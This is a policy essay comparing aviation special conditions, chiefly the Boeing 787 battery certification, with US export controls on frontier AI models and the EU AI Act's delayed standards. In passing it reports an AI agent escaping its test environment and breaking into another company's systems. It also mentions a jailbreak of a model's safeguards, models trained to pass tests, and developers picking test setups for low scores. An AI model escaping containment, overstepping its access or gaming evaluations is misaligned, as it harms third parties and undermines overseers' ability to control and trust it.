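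Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler told the committee that the ban "wasn't based on a phone call". He argued that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that makes such assessments. He acknowledged that the letter had not gone through a review by several departments, but maintained that the law did not require one. His answer may be legally sound, but it gives other developers no guidance on avoiding a similar letter. How to avoid one is even less clear if, as Anthropic reports, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

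### The Commerce Department's AI centre

CAISI later became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

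In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs.

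Neither report gives an example of the White House changing a result. But outsiders could not notice such a change if the centre publishes nothing, so the end of publication may matter more than the new reporting line. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions, but said in a statement that Trump had commissioned a council of science advisers to report on risks and would ensure continued US leadership.

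### Compared with a special condition

The FAA's procedure for one-off decisions differs from the American approach to AI on four points.

| | FAA special condition | June 2026 export controls | Testing under Executive Order 14409 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published reasons | The FAA explains what is novel and why its existing rules are inadequate. | None. The letter to Anthropic was private. | The order does not require any. |
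| Public comment | Usually before the final text, otherwise afterwards. | None. | None. Officials consulted selected companies. |
| Stated safety benchmark | As safe as the existing rules require. | None beyond an "unacceptable risk". | A classified threshold. |
| Appeal | A federal appeals court can review the condition. | The under secretary can reconsider, but the courts have little power. | The order creates no right that a company could enforce. |

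The appeal gave Anthropic particularly weak protection. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions like Lutnick's from the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court. The company could have asked Under Secretary Kessler to reconsider, but Kessler's own bureau had issued the letter.

Speed and secrecy explain only part of the difference. The FAA has ways to handle urgent cases and sensitive information. The Commerce Department could similarly have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June and published its reasons a week or two later, without the details of the jailbreak. A judge could hear an appeal in private.

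A safety benchmark would have been harder to supply. Anthropic in effect offered one when it argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use. Lutnick could have accepted that comparison and asked for proof. He could instead have set an absolute limit on what a model may help an attacker do. But if Anthropic's tests were right, a limit strict enough to prohibit what the Amazon demonstration showed would also have ruled out GPT-5.5.

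## Whether regulators can set sound conditions before tests exist

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, nobody had an agreed test for whether the model was safe to release. The FAA faced a similar gap in September 2004, when Boeing told the agency that its new long-haul airliner, the 787, would carry large rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. No large passenger aircraft then had these as permanent equipment, and no aviation standard covered how to test them. The general battery rules dated from 1965, with additions in the 1970s for nickel-cadmium batteries. The FAA wrote special conditions without such a standard, and investigators later examined the result in great detail, so the 787 is good evidence on how well a regulator can set conditions before tests exist.

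### Nine conditions for the Boeing 787's batteries

A lithium-ion cell can go into thermal runaway, in which its heat speeds up the reactions that produce it, until the cell releases hot gas or catches fire. In its final notice, published in October 2007, the FAA explained that these cells were much more prone to thermal runaway than older batteries, particularly when overcharged, and that some contain a flammable liquid.

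The FAA set nine conditions. Boeing had to keep the cells at safe temperatures and pressures in any foreseeable charging condition, for example, and stop hazardous amounts of toxic gas from building up in the aircraft. It also had to control charging automatically and provide a way to disconnect a battery that overheated or failed. Condition 2, the broadest, required the design to "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

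The only public comments came from the Air Line Pilots Association. Among other things, the pilots wanted crews to have a way to put out a battery fire in flight. The FAA replied that the conditions were meant to prevent such fires, and it made no changes.

None of the nine conditions named a test. Boeing and the FAA agreed on the tests separately, and the FAA approved that plan in January 2007, more than three months before it published the draft conditions. By the time the pilots could comment on what Boeing had to achieve, the FAA had already approved how Boeing would prove it.

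### How Boeing showed compliance

Boeing hired the French company Thales to design part of the electrical system, and Thales hired GS Yuasa, a Japanese manufacturer, to make the batteries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, later reconstructed how the three companies had shown that the batteries were safe.

According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing classed a battery fire as catastrophic, so its probability had to be below one in a billion per flight hour. The limit for smoke without fire was one in 10 million. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could start a fire and designed strong protections against it. Boeing assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would at worst make that one cell release smoke.

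The main evidence for this assumption was a single test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell heated up and smoked, while its neighbours grew warmer but did not release gas. GS Yuasa tested an early version of the battery at a typical flight temperature, not at the battery's maximum of 70°C. It also did not electrically ground the battery case, which would be grounded in the aircraft. The companies mentioned other nail tests, but the NTSB could find no documentation of them.

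GS Yuasa based the failure rate on about 14,000 similar cells it had sold for industrial use, none of which had failed. From this, Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would release gas or smoke about once in 10 million flight hours. The sample may have been large enough. A 787 battery has eight cells, so 14,000 cells that had each run for two years without failing would have supported roughly that rate with 95% confidence. The weak step was assuming that cells would fail as rarely in an aircraft as in a factory. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the two environments.

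There had been warnings before the FAA approved the aircraft in August 2011. In November 2006 a development battery went into thermal runaway while a supplier was charging it for a test, and started a fire in the supplier's building. In July 2009 a cell released its contents in a laboratory, most likely after an internal short circuit. The neighbouring cells survived, and Boeing later cited this as further evidence that runaway would not spread, although the test was not designed to answer that question.

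### Two failures in 52,000 flight hours

On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. The passengers and crew had already left, and one firefighter suffered a minor burn. The failure began with a short circuit in one cell and spread to the others. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing.

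The world's 787s had flown less than 52,000 hours in total by the time two batteries had failed. Boeing's predicted rate implied about 0.005 failures in that time, so the batteries were failing hundreds of times more often than it had estimated. If the estimate was right, the chance of two failures so early was well below one in 10,000, which makes bad luck a poor explanation.

The FAA grounded the American 787s on 16 January, and authorities in other countries did the same. The Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* reproduces the FAA's emergency order, which required operators to modify the battery system or take other approved action before flying again. In April the FAA accepted a redesign. A second Department of Transportation notice lists the required changes, including new batteries and chargers, enclosures around the batteries, and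 new ducts. The steel enclosures were meant to contain a battery that had failed completely, and the ducts carried smoke out of the aircraft. The 2007 conditions had not required that much protection.

### A sound requirement with a weak proof

Condition 2 prohibited almost exactly what happened at Boston, so the wording of the special conditions was not the problem. But according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), Boeing and FAA officials testified that they had believed only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. So they saw no need for a short-circuit test to show compliance with condition 2, and the certification plan did not include one.

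By 2000, researchers outside aviation who supported the US Department of Energy's work on car batteries had already found that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway, which could spread to other cells and start a fire. FAA staff had consulted a committee of aviation and battery specialists on the conditions, but relied mainly on Boeing to decide which tests were necessary. The NTSB recommended that the FAA set up a panel of independent experts whenever practicable, as early as possible in a project, because aircraft makers find it very hard to change a design later.

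The NTSB also criticised the lack of any document connecting each special condition to the assumptions behind it and the test that would prove it. Without one, reviewers could easily miss that the most important assumption rested on a single nail-penetration test. Some reviewers were Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement that drew much heavier criticism after the 737 MAX crashes. The NTSB faulted Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA for not noticing this failure.

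A joint team from the FAA and Boeing reached a more favourable conclusion in 2014, finding that the 787 "was soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective ways to find and correct problems. The team was judging its own employers, but its view on correction was reasonable because nobody died and the FAA grounded the aircraft within hours of the second failure.

Even if the FAA had waited for a standard, a battery could have met it without anyone checking for the fault that grounded the 787. The FAA set up a committee in 2006 to write the standard, with Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa among the members. In 2008 the committee published DO-311, which covers rechargeable lithium batteries in aircraft. In 2014 the FAA was still working with the committee to add a test that forces a single cell into thermal runaway.

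Even in 2014, experts did not agree on how to run such a test. When the NTSB drove a nail into a hot, ungrounded battery, every cell went into runaway. In a repeat test with a cool, grounded battery, only the damaged cell went into runaway, but an electric arc welded it to the battery case. The NTSB then compared three ways of short-circuiting one cell, and the peak temperature at the same spot ranged from about 240°C to 375°C. A developer choosing the method would have had a lot of influence over the result.

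The Boeing 787 case suggests that a regulator can write a sound requirement before a good test exists, but can't reliably judge whether a product meets it. Postponement would not have solved this problem in 2008, but an independent expert might have by asking why Boeing was so sure about short circuits.

### Radio fields and aircraft networks

Accident investigators study failures, so their reports can't show how often special conditions succeed. Judging by the numbers the FAA assigns to its special conditions, it issued about 530 for large aeroplanes between September 2007 and June 2026, or roughly 28 a year. Some of these dealt with the same problem repeatedly until the regulators wrote a general rule.

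One such problem was interference from strong radio fields. Radar, radio and television transmitters posed little danger to older aircraft, but in the late 1970s manufacturers began to propose civil aircraft whose essential controls were electronic. The FAA commissioned work on the subject from a military research centre in 1987, according to In Compliance Magazine's *High Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF)*, but did not propose a general rule until February 2006. The FAA's *High-Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF) Protection for Aircraft Electrical and Electronic Systems* (2007) made protection a general requirement, about 20 years after the research contract and nearly 30 after the first vulnerable designs. The FAA was still publishing a one-off condition on radio fields, for a Cessna business jet, ten days before the general rule came out.

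The radio-field conditions had an advantage over the condition for Boeing's batteries because they specified a field strength. A manufacturer could test equipment in a laboratory at 100 volts per metre, or 200 for helicopters that fly by sight and may pass closer to transmitters. Engineers can measure the field around a radar station and reproduce it, so laboratory results are a good guide to how the equipment will perform in flight.

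Manufacturers trusted these conditions enough to defend them. When the FAA proposed to test all equipment under the new rule, an association of aircraft makers and the electronics company Rockwell Collins objected that retesting equipment already approved under special conditions would be expensive and add little safety. The FAA agreed that many of these systems had a proven record in service. It let manufacturers keep using them in new installations for five years if they had not changed the design in a way that affected its protection and could supply the original test data.

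Network security has a shorter history and looks more like AI. Modern aircraft connect to maintenance laptops, airport networks, satellites and passengers' devices, and an attacker might use any of these connections. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) traces the agency's special conditions on this subject to the 787 and dates the practice from 2009. The conditions require a manufacturer to keep intruders out of important systems, prevent harmful changes to them, and write procedures that maintain this protection in service.

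The FAA asked an advisory committee for a general rule in 2014 and received unanimous recommendations in 2016. Its European counterpart, EASA, adopted rules based on them in July 2020. The FAA did not propose its own until August 2024, and by June 2026 it had not sent a final version to the White House for review (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). That month the FAA published another network security condition, for a change to the Boeing 757.

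The FAA began setting these conditions before the industry had standards for meeting them. The first applicants followed positions that FAA staff had set out in issue papers. Later, a standards organisation published guidance documents, and manufacturers asked to use those instead. The general rule would keep the substance of the conditions, so the FAA evidently thinks it got the requirements about right. But the evidence that they work is weaker than it is for the conditions on radio fields, because an aircraft that nobody has hacked may be secure or may never have faced a capable attacker.

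The FAA acknowledges that writing the same kind of condition for so long has drawbacks. Requirements can differ between projects and between countries, which makes certification slower and more expensive for both the regulator and the manufacturer. But if the FAA had written a general rule in 2009, it would have done so without seeing how the first few manufacturers solved the problem.

### Electric aircraft that take off vertically

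New electric aircraft that take off vertically are the extreme case of this method, because regulators have had to write whole sets of criteria for them. EASA published a special condition for small aircraft of this kind in July 2019. The FAA first planned to treat most of them as small aeroplanes with some special conditions, and in 2020 it agreed a certification basis on those terms with Joby Aviation, a Californian manufacturer. In 2022 the FAA decided to treat them as a special class instead. It published draft criteria for Joby's aircraft that November and the final version in March 2024. In May 2024 it published criteria for a rival aircraft by Archer Aviation.

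Joby therefore spent years on a design while the FAA changed its decision on which rules applied. Such changes create a different problem from a strict requirement, which a company can at least plan for. In December 2025, the manufacturers complained to Congress mainly about missing standards and an opaque process. The radio-equipment makers had similarly wanted assurance that the FAA would again accept tests it had accepted before.

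At the time of that hearing, Joby still had no type certificate, 21 months after getting its final criteria. As with the 787's batteries, the regulator could set its requirements well before the manufacturer could prove it had met them. In this case, at least, the aircraft could not carry paying passengers in the meantime.

### Aviation's own wait for machine-learning standards

Aviation regulators don't have finished standards for machine learning either. To certify ordinary aircraft software, a developer traces each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to a test of that code. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers usually can't identify the part that meets a particular requirement. This makes it hard to supply the kind of traceability that the NTSB wanted for the 787.

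In July 2024, the FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use, and it recommends starting with low-risk applications and relying on industry standards where possible. The roadmap does not bind manufacturers. Anyone who wants to certify a neural network for an American aircraft still has to work out the requirements with the FAA for that project.

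EASA is further along. Barr and Imroz (2025), in *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry*, trace its work to a task force of October 2018. EASA published its first roadmap in February 2020 and its first usable guidance, for systems that assist a human, in December 2021. In February 2023 it proposed to extend the guidance to systems that share work with a human. It planned no guidance on fully autonomous systems before 2028. In November 2025 EASA turned part of this work into its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, open for comment until February 2026. Further proposals would apply the general text to particular parts of aviation.

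Both regulators expect to rely on a standard for developing and certifying machine learning in aircraft that two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing together. The standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. Its first version concentrates on models that developers train in advance and then freeze.

EASA took seven years to go from a task force to a formal proposal, for systems much narrower than a frontier model. An aircraft maker can specify that a network will recognise runways in daylight from a certain range of heights, and then test it across that range. The provider of a general-purpose model can't write an equivalent specification, because users can ask the model for anything. Aviation regulators have made the problem manageable by restricting what machine learning may do and allowing more only as the methods improved.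 An AI regulator could similarly limit deployment, but it would be starting with products that hundreds of millions of people already use for all kinds of purposes.

### What AI has in place of an agreed baseline

A special condition for an aircraft takes its level of safety from the general rules, but AI has hardly any general rules. Such a baseline also helps reveal problems after approval. Boeing had committed to one failure in 10 million hours for the 787, so anyone could see after two failures that something was badly wrong. An AI developer that has promised only to keep risk "acceptable" can claim that two serious incidents are consistent with its promise. A special condition for an AI model should therefore include a prediction of how often specified incidents will happen after release, even if the number is rough. Officials would then have a reason to reopen the approval if the model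 did much worse than predicted.

### Failures that are harder to measure

Aviation engineers measure temperature, voltage and field strength, which mean the same thing every year, but tests of AI models become outdated. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of it and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for the company's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

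A test that every new model passes can't show which model is more capable, but it can still show whether a restriction applies, such as one on any model that completes a certain attack. The test is less useful when the regulator needs to know how far a model exceeds the limit, or wants to compare a new model with an older one that also got a perfect score.

The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. As with the grounded and ungrounded batteries, the result depended heavily on test details that a casual reader would skip. A developer that wants a low score has an incentive to choose the less favourable setup, so a special condition has to specify the setup or let an independent team try several.

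Unlike a battery, an AI model can also be trained for a test. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of developers, evaluators, customers, funders and a regulator to study one remedy, keeping the test questions private. In the simulation, private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few. The study was meant to generate hypotheses, so it is only a reason to be careful about assuming that private questions will fix a bad test. An official would still have to check whether models that do well on the test also do well in real use.

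Network security is the best example of an aviation rule that doesn't rely on a neat measurement. The FAA has no agreed number for how hard an aircraft must be to hack. It requires the manufacturer to identify possible attacks, assess how serious and likely they are, and install protections, and then FAA officials decide whether this is enough. An AI regulator could write a condition on misuse in much the same form. But an aircraft manufacturer knows which systems an attacker must not reach and can isolate them from the outside world, whereas an AI model's dangerous ability is often part of what customers are paying for.

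### More products and less time

Boeing applied for approval of the 787 in March 2003 and received it in August 2011. During that time, the FAA took three years to issue conditions for the plane's batteries after first hearing about them. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An agency working at the FAA's pace would finish setting conditions for a model long after the developer had replaced it.

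The pace of new releases is a bigger problem than their number. The FAA issues roughly 28 special conditions a year for large aeroplanes alone. An AI agency working at that rate might well cover a year's frontier models, especially if it reused text, as the FAA does for lithium batteries, for which it had standard wording by November 2022. But the agency would spend most of its time working out what the evidence means for each new model, and it could not copy that analysis from the previous one.

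An approved aircraft design also stays much the same for years, and a manufacturer that changes it significantly has to go back to the FAA. An AI developer can change a model's instructions, safeguards and tools in an afternoon, and customers can connect it to software the developer has never seen. Regulators would have to specify in the condition which changes require a new test. If they chose badly, they would either be overwhelmed by trivial updates or miss important ones.

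### Capabilities that nobody chose

Boeing decided to use lithium-ion batteries and told the FAA seven years before it delivered the first 787. Anthropic did not choose Mythos Preview's hacking ability in the same way, and learned how strong it was by testing the existing model. A regulator can't write a special condition for a feature the developer doesn't yet know about, although the forecasts during training that Salvador proposes would give it some warning.

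The danger may also begin before there is a product to approve. The development battery that burned in 2006 damaged a supplier's building, and the people at risk were mostly those who worked there. When OpenAI's agent escaped from its test environment in 2026, it broke into another company's systems. A condition that applied only from release would not have covered that incident. The regulator would need authority over training and internal testing, which Salvador's proposal would give it.

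A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can correct a mistaken approval almost immediately, if someone notices the mistake. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer in one evening, whereas airlines waited about three months for their 787s to return to service, and engineers had to modify each aircraft by hand. If the public can download a model's files, nobody can recall the copies, so a regulator would need far more confidence before allowing its release.

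### Can temporary conditions make up for uncertainty?

Supporters of one-off conditions have a good reply to much of this. A permanent rule has to be right for years, but a condition that expires in six months only has to be better than none. If the regulator learns that a condition was too strict or too lenient, it can change the next one. Collingridge's advice to prefer choices that are easy to correct supports this approach.

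The reply is persuasive for limited access. A regulator doesn't need to know exactly how dangerous a model is to let 50 vetted organisations use it for a few months, since a mistake would affect few people and officials could withdraw permission. The regulator needs much better evidence to allow general release, particularly of a model that anyone can download. The weaker the tests are, the more conditions should restrict exposure rather than certify that the model is safe.

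An expiry date on the FAA's approval would not by itself have prevented the 787's battery fire at Boston. Airlines had flown the aircraft for more than a year before the fire. If the FAA had reviewed its approval after six months, it would have found a clean record and probably renewed the approval. A review would have helped only if the agency had brought in new evidence, such as results from a harder test or the opinion of a sceptical expert from the car industry. Reviewing an AI model that has caused no visible harm has the same limit, because successful attackers rarely tell the developer how they did it.

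Regulators also find it hard to keep temporary measures temporary. The FAA has been writing network security conditions for about 17 years, and its radio-field conditions stayed in use until it issued a general rule, though it set a time limit on the old radio-field approvals when it replaced them. Drafters of AI conditions could set a date by which the agency must either write a general rule on a recurring subject or explain publicly why it is not ready to.

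### Evidence that would settle the question

No one in this debate has yet used all the evidence in the aviation record. A researcher could record whether a test standard existed when the FAA wrote each of the roughly 530 special conditions for large aeroplanes since September 2007. The researcher could then compare predicted failure rates with actual rates in service, and count how often the FAA had to tighten a condition or ground an aircraft. If the conditions written before a standard existed did about as well as the others, the 787 was an unlucky exception. If they did much worse, the case for special conditions in AI would be considerably weaker, since AI has even fewer established tests.

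AI would need its own trial, because a good record in aviation could depend on stable measurements and slow development that AI may lack. Before a developer releases a model, two independent teams could each write conditions for the same novel capability, choose their own tests, and predict what would happen after release. They would file their predictions with a regulator so that nobody could change them later. If the teams often disagreed about whether the same model passed, the conditions would not be sound enough to justify a refusal. If they agreed but misjudged what users and attackers did after release, the tests would be at fault.

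A trial with a few models would be enough to reveal errors as large as Boeing's, which was off by a factor of hundreds. It could not test predictions about rare catastrophes, because no one can confirm a very low probability by watching a handful of products for six months. Regulators could reasonably start by testing their predictions about harms that happen often enough to count, such as successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

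## How long the wait for standards lasts in the EU

A regulator can tolerate rough, temporary conditions for a few months, but it is harder to do so for several years. The best evidence of how long the wait for standards lasts in the EU comes from the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Commission requested standards to support those duties in May 2023, and the first one gained legal effect in October 2026, nearly three and a half years later.

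### From a request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request, in which the Commission lists the legal requirements the standard must turn into technical detail. The European standards body CEN and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC, can refuse a request. They accepted the request on AI and gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Experts from companies, universities and campaign groups join the committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings and explain the law but do not draft or vote.

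When a working group has a mature draft, the national bodies open it to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, and the national bodies vote on the draft. The working group then decides what to do about each comment. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text, and if it passes, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

A published standard gives a company no legal protection until the European Commission decides that it satisfies the law. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to the articles of the law. The Commission described its checklist for this decision in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For example, tests must be reproducible, and the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity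 begins only then. A member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

For AI, the Commission does this assessment with its own staff and checks drafts early, so that a working group doesn't learn of a fatal problem after years of work. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

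### Three deadlines and one standard

The Commission's request of 22 May 2023 set a deadline of April 2025. The EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, so the committee began work on standards for a law whose text could still change. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. That December, a senior official at the Dutch data protection authority told Euronews that there was "still a lot of work to be done". In April 2025, the standards bodies expected to finish in 2026, according to Kroet in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*.

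The European Commission then set an unrealistic deadline. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that matched the final Act. The new request covers ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission acknowledged that these were "technically complex and novel", but gave the standards bodies until 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The committee's secretariat seems to have been working to a different date. Its slides for national officials, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the new deadline as August 2026.

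In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures and a third target date, the last quarter of 2026. One standard, EN 18286, has met it. It explains how an AI provider should run its quality management system, which is the set of procedures for controlling and documenting how it develops and maintains its AI systems. Public comments closed on 22 January 2026, and the standards bodies approved the text in June. They adopted it on 12 July and published it by the end of the month.

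EN 18286 has a citation in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026 through a Commission decision, which is why some accounts give October as the month of publication. Once the Act's quality management requirements start to apply in December 2027, a company that follows the standard can expect authorities to presume that it meets them.

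A provider of software for sorting CVs still has no harmonised standard on how accurate the software must be or how to test it for bias, although CEN-CENELEC says in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that its quality management standard "changes everything". In October 2026 all the other planned standards were still in development. The cybersecurity draft reached public enquiry only in May, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its planned publication date. In January 2026 the committee expected to finish several others by April 2027. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it again.

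The European Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose AI models by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

### Why the committee is slow

The people involved agree on several causes of the delay but emphasise different ones. The committee's secretariat blames the complexity of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. At a meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs from inside the committee.

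In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith says the committee has hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls it the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the field has seen. But it is short of people who understand machine learning, know how to write a testable requirement, and have an employer willing to pay for their time. The newsletter reports that the group writing the standard on datasets needed more contributions two and a half years after the Commission's request.

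Large committees are also slow to agree. In late 2025 the group on risk management was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, and was still clarifying which organisations the standard applied to.

A deeper problem, according to Smith, is that the Commission wants standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". European committees can often save years of work by adopting an international standard. The Commission considered whether an existing one on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, could cover the Act's requirements on quality management. It concluded that the standard and the Act had different aims and that their concepts of "risk" differed too much. JTC 21 therefore had to write EN 18286 itself.

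The Commission also contributed to the delay. It changed its request for standards when the Act was finished, and it sent drafts back for more work after reviewing them. In late 2025 the cybersecurity group was rewriting its whole draft because officials had found that it could not support a presumption of conformity. Raising the problem then was probably better than rejecting a finished standard a year later, but the rewrite helps explain why the draft did not reach the public until May.

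Funding could ease the shortage of experts fairly quickly. The Commission already pays for some of them, and StandICT.eu, an EU programme, has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts on standards for digital technology. Funding helps much less when nobody yet knows what a standard should require. A committee can record a consensus among engineers, but Ziosi and colleagues found no stable consensus on frontier models.

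### The fast track and its critics

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that changed who writes the standards and how much say others have. They asked the committee to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the national bodies approved it at the public enquiry. Two weeks earlier, they had postponed any new project that the Commission hadn't requested, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

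Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025) by the law firm CMS. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC defended themselves in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, pointing out that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, which would remain open to everyone.

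According to the same statement, if a standard skips the formal vote, the committee will deal with the public's comments in the *next* version. This weakens the defence, because CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard with a serious mistake that someone had already found during the enquiry. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, but that would cancel the time saved. CEN and CENELEC may not have used the shortcut for EN 18286, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists a vote on formal approval that closed on 11 June 2026. If they did not, the quickest of the AI standards went through the ordinary procedure.

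The fast track made an old imbalance more important, because a small drafting group of people who are already active is likely to favour organisations that could afford to be active. In slides for committee officers, ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. The national bodies hold the votes, and the confederation does not have 34 experts to send one to each. It can give a formal opinion, but finds that this has "limited teeth". The EU gives it an average of about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not only those for AI.

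Small organisations have some influence. A body representing small businesses chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and presents the standard as a gain for consumers in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that later objected to the postponement, raised the issue of openness with the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public should know who was writing rules with legal effect. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

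The Commission replied that it did not know the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who said what. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But the "independents" might include the consultants whose clients the complainant wanted to know about, which weakens this evidence.

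The two sides also disagreed about the law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a draft is not yet part of EU law, so the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided this point (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

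Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and suggested how.

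The decision's assessment of the Commission's conduct is reasonable, but the complaint made the stronger case about what outsiders can check. Publishing a list of participants and their employers would hardly have slowed the work. It would also have helped outsiders see whether companies that gain from a delay are causing one, which matters when deadlines depend on standards. Nobody has shown that companies are doing this, but the public record is too incomplete to rule it out.

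### Radio equipment

The EU had recently faced a similar delay with cybersecurity standards for wireless products, such as phones, smartwatches and connected toys. The Commission decided that, from August 2024, manufacturers would have to protect networks, personal data and payments. It requested standards in August 2022, but they were late, so it postponed the duties by a year.

Smith writes that until the standards had legal effect, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body because they could not assess their own products. The standards, a three-part series called EN 18031, received their citation in January 2025, six months before the new start date. The duties began in August 2025 without another postponement.

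This is modest evidence in favour of postponing to a fixed date, since the standards arrived in time and the date was not postponed again. But the Commission cited them with restrictions. EN 18031 allowed products to let users choose not to set a password, and the Commission refused to presume that such products were secure. It also excluded parts of the standards on parental controls for toys and on updates for equipment that handles money. Manufacturers of these products still lacked the legal certainty they had waited for.

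A committee can thus meet its deadline and still answer the most disputed question badly. The standard didn't settle the matter of missing passwords, even though engineers had known for decades that they were a security risk. A bad answer seems at least as likely for AI, where the disputed questions include how much bias or error is acceptable.

Other industries have waited longer. Smith says that the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, and suggests that AI might be a little harder to standardize than cement.

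### Common specifications and guidelines

If standards are late, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself. A high-risk system that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. The Commission can write them only if it has requested a standard, the standards bodies have not delivered an adequate one on time, and it does not expect one to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period.

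The standards bodies missed two formal deadlines, but the Commission told the Ombudsman in its reply that it was not planning any common specifications. It valued the consensus and technical knowledge that a committee brings, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. The condition about a reasonable period may also have been an obstacle, because the committee always had drafts in preparation.

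There is also a practical reason for caution, because the Commission would need many of the same scarce experts and face the same lack of settled methods. A text that a dozen officials wrote in a hurry might be worse than a late standard, and companies would have less reason to accept it. But the Commission gave up some leverage over a slow committee by announcing that it had no plans to write its own text.

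Article 41 is no help at all with frontier models at present. The Commission can use it only after requesting a standard.

Guidelines are the easier stopgap because the Commission can issue them without a committee. They do not create a presumption of conformity, and they have been late too. The Commission missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. By mid-June it had released a draft, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarised in *EU AI Act* (2026). These guidelines help a company work out whether the duties apply to its product, but they do not replace a standard on how to meet those duties.

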